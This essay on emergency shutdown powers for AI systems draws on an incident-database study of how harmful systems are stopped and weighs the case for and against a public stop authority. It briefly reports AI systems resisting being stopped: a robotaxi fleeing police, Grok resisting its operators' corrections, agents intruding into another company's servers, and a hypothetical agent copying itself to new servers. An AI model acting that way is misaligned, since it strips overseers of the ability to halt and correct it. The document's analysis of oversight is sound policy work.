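Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses, to find out how often anyone stops a harmful AI system. The May 2026 version held 1,480 incidents. He set aside 80 to develop the coding rules and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, code the other 1,400 independently. He gave both the same summary and up to eight reports on each incident. He then excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

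In 972 of these, or 80%, nobody and nothing stopped the system. The other 241 stops came mostly from institutions:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A decision by a company or other private institution | 76 |
| An order from a government agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cutting it off | 34 |
| An automatic technical cutoff | 32 |

Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day after it began posting racist messages. By the time an Australian court set aside a debt that the automated "robodebt" system had wrongly raised against a welfare recipient, the government had already stopped raising debts that way.

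Perez then asked whether a stop would have been possible in the 972 other cases. In 340, somebody could have stopped the system but didn't. In the remaining 632, a stop was possible in principle but something was missing. Most often this was the authority to order or carry out a stop, but the pattern reverses for physical harms and autonomous systems:

| Cases in which a stop was possible but absent | Authority missing | Technology missing |
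|---|---|---|
| All | 506 | 126 |
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 |
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 |
| Systems that don't act autonomously | 467 | 71 |
| Systems that assist a person's decision | 34 | 25 |
| Autonomous systems | 5 | 30 |

The count of 506 gaps in authority depends heavily on how deepfakes are classified. Perez classifies harmful AI-generated content that spreads through platforms as a gap in authority, reasoning that victims mainly lack a legal duty they can invoke and a remedy that works across borders. But Perez also acknowledges that no technology can reliably screen such content in advance. Someone who gave this more weight could classify many of these cases as gaps in technology. Informational harms account for 236 of the 506 cases, and reclassifying 191 would make technology the more common missing element.

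The coding is also uncertain. The two models agreed in 80% of incidents on what had stopped a system, but in only 60% on whether a stop had been feasible. There is no agreement figure for the choice between authority and technology. Perez settled the disagreements using rules he had fixed beforehand. He also rechecked 24 mostly difficult cases on which the models had agreed, and changed the coding of five.

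The choice of database probably makes stops look rarer than they are. Suppose people halt 500 of 1,000 dangerous episodes in time, and the database records only 125 of those but all 500 of the others. Then 80% of its entries would show no stop, although the true figure was 50%. Under Perez's rules, withdrawing a system after a harm is complete also doesn't count as a stop, so a fatal crash that lasts two seconds is a case without a stop even if the maker withdraws the software the next day.

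Only two of the 1,213 incidents involved a system that resisted being stopped. In one, a Cruise robotaxi drove away from a police officer who had pulled it over. The other was the Grok episode about South Africa, in which Perez counts the chatbot as having resisted its operators' first corrections. This example is doubtful because xAI attributed the behaviour to a change someone had made to the system prompt. The low number is weak evidence about current agents, because the database version predates the Hugging Face intrusion and the other incidents of summer 2026.

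The study supports different laws for different harms. Victims of deepfakes need someone with a duty to act. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, without a court order. A power to shut down frontier models would do little for these victims, because no official would withdraw a model from millions of people over one faked video. For autonomous systems, the study's figures support a duty to build a working stop mechanism, although they cover only 35 such cases.

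### The case for a public power

People harmed by an AI system may have no contract with its developer and no way to switch it off. Hugging Face, for example, could defend its own servers but could not stop OpenAI's agents at their source. A company in that position could ask a court for an injunction, but would first need to know whom to sue. A public authority with access to incident reports might find that out sooner, and could act for many victims at once.

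Developers also have a conflict of interest. They know the most about what their models can do, but they lose money and reputation when they withdraw one. OpenAI's staff saw an alert in June and allowed the test to continue. They may have made an honest mistake about the danger, but the company judging whether the warning was serious enough also stood to lose from stopping. Moran described the public interest more broadly in *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue* as "making sure humans keep the capability to control the technology we build".

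Agencies in other fields can act before an investigation is complete. In 2019 the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded every Boeing 737 MAX on preliminary evidence. A public authority can also compel companies to work together when none of them can stop a system alone. When the Conficker computer worm began spreading in 2008, security firms, domain registries and service providers formed a voluntary coalition against it, but one participant recalled that the coalition "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". Perez would therefore extend emergency powers to cover cloud companies, model hosts and the gateways between agents and their tools. No AI law now covers any of these.

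The need for speed is a weaker argument for government shutdown powers than it appears, because a developer that wants to stop its own model will nearly always be faster than a government. By the time OpenAI understood the intrusion, it was already trying to shut the agents down, and a government order would not have helped it find the version it had missed. Government power matters most when a company refuses to act or hasn't recognised the danger, and in both cases officials need information from someone other than the company.

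That information could come from safety employees at frontier developers, whom California and Connecticut protect when they report serious dangers. It could also come from independent evaluators. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing such evaluators inside laboratories with the access of an employee and a right to publish, and both Anthropic and OpenAI committed to this voluntarily. Perez would also give weight to evidence from the organisations that use AI systems. If a benefits office had credible evidence that its agent met the conditions for a stop, the authority would have to examine that evidence and give a reasoned decision by a deadline.

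### The case against

A government that can shut down an AI service can also use the threat of a shutdown to influence the service's answers. Suppose a chatbot used by half the country gives unwelcome answers about a minister shortly before an election. An official could mention the shutdown power to the company's managers, and they might change the answers without any order that a court could review. The June directive does not prove that the government had such a motive, but outsiders had no good way to rule it out because the government published neither the directive nor its evidence.

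A shutdown largely harms people who did nothing wrong. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. Some could use another model instead, but a clinic that had built its appointment system around Fable 5 might have needed days to switch. As more services depend on a few models, a mistaken order will do more damage, and officials will hesitate longer before giving a justified one.

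Evidence about a new danger is also likely to be weak when officials have to decide. This is less decisive than it seems, because weak evidence can justify a short stop. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, H the harm per day that a stop would then prevent, and C what the stop costs per day. A stop is worthwhile if

pH > C

Suppose the harm (H) would be $1 billion a day and the shutdown costs (C) $30 million a day. The shutdown is then justified if the probability of harm (p) is above 3%. At 5%, it prevents an expected $50 million of harm a day. If investigators then find nothing and p falls to 1%, it prevents an expected $10 million a day, which is less than it costs, and the authority should lift it.

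H counts only the harm that the stop would prevent. If an attacker can get the same help from another public model, H is small even when the danger is real. Anthropic made this point about GPT-5.5, and it is a better objection to the directive than the weakness of the evidence alone. Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, but officials required to estimate them would have to explain what a stop was meant to achieve.

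The June episode also weakens the case for leaving the law as it is. Anthropic's users faced a shutdown even though there was no dedicated shutdown law, and the lack of one meant that it took place without published reasons or a clear path to review. A good statute would therefore help both people who fear abuse of shutdown powers and people who fear AI, provided that officials could not avoid its safeguards by going back to export controls. The AI Kill Switch Act has no provision to prevent them from doing so.

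### Limiting the damage of a wrong order

Perez would require every emergency order to state its reasons, name the activity it stops and affect other users as little as possible. The order would expire after a short period unless the authority showed again that it was necessary. A time limit is the simplest protection against an order that stays in force after the evidence no longer supports it. But investigators may need longer than the limit allows, and officials may renew an order out of habit. The AI Kill Switch Act has no time limit.

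Judges are better placed to detect an official who has exceeded the law or invented a pretext than to decide whether a jailbreak is dangerous, for which they may need expert evidence that takes weeks to prepare. The bill sets deadlines for the company and the Secretary but none for the court, so a company could win its case after losing most of its customers. Lawmakers could instead make the order lapse unless the government gets a judge to confirm it within a few days. The order would still take effect at once.

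Graded measures reduce the harm from a mistaken order from the first hour. In June, the government could have asked Anthropic to route all requests to find or repair software flaws to a weaker model until the company had a better classifier. Most users would hardly have noticed. The same approach would be dangerous against an agent that was copying itself to new servers, because a full stop might no longer work by the time officials ordered one. An order should therefore start with the mildest measure that would stop the harm if the authorities are right about the danger.

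Compensation shifts the financial loss from a wrong order to the state, but does not prevent the order. The AI Kill Switch Act provides none. If the state had to compensate a developer for every order, officials might hesitate to stop a dangerous system, and a careless company could profit from its own failure. It seems fairer to compensate a developer only if a court finds that the order had no reasonable basis. Customers have a stronger claim because they are not at fault either way, but paying hundreds of millions of them would be impractical.

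Keeping services going may help users more than money would. Perez proposes that hospitals, banks and utilities have a duty to maintain a minimum service during an interruption, enough to sort patients by urgency or authorise payments. A benefits office could keep a list of claimants who can't wait and pay them by hand. Such preparation costs money every year, even when no one orders a shutdown, but it protects against ordinary breakdowns and makes a necessary shutdown easier to order.

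### When a stopped system may start again

Some shutdown orders are meant to last. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo company Everalbum delete models it had built from users' faces without proper consent. A later order banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition in its shops for five years. Deletion is hard to verify because a model's weights can be copied, and in both cases the agency relied on the company's sworn statement.

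An emergency stop is different because people expect the system to return to service. Perez wants each order to specify the conditions for resumption and who may certify that the company has met them. A condition such as "show that the model is safe" could turn a temporary stop into a ban, because no developer can fully meet it. Developers can meet a narrower condition such as "block this bypass", as Anthropic's new classifier showed, but it does not cover the next bypass.

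A workable condition for resuming operation would require the developer to find the cause of the fault, repair it and let someone else test the repair against the original fault and close variations on it. The developer should not be the only judge, because it wants to resume. The authority that ordered the shutdown may be reluctant to admit that the order was unnecessary, so an independent evaluator would be a better choice if one with enough access exists.

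The order should also state whether the system may restart if nobody decides by the deadline. It could let the system restart unless the authority renews the stop, or keep it off until the company proves that the system is ready. For a model that clinics and schools rely on, it seems right to make the authority renew the stop after the first few days. If an agent has broken into another company's servers, its developer should have to show that it can contain the agent before running it again.

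Before the notice agent restarted, somebody would have to empty the mailing queue, because the drafts in it might still contain the sums that caused the shutdown. The agent could then start with 100 letters, and an officer would compare each one with the claimant's payslips before it was mailed.
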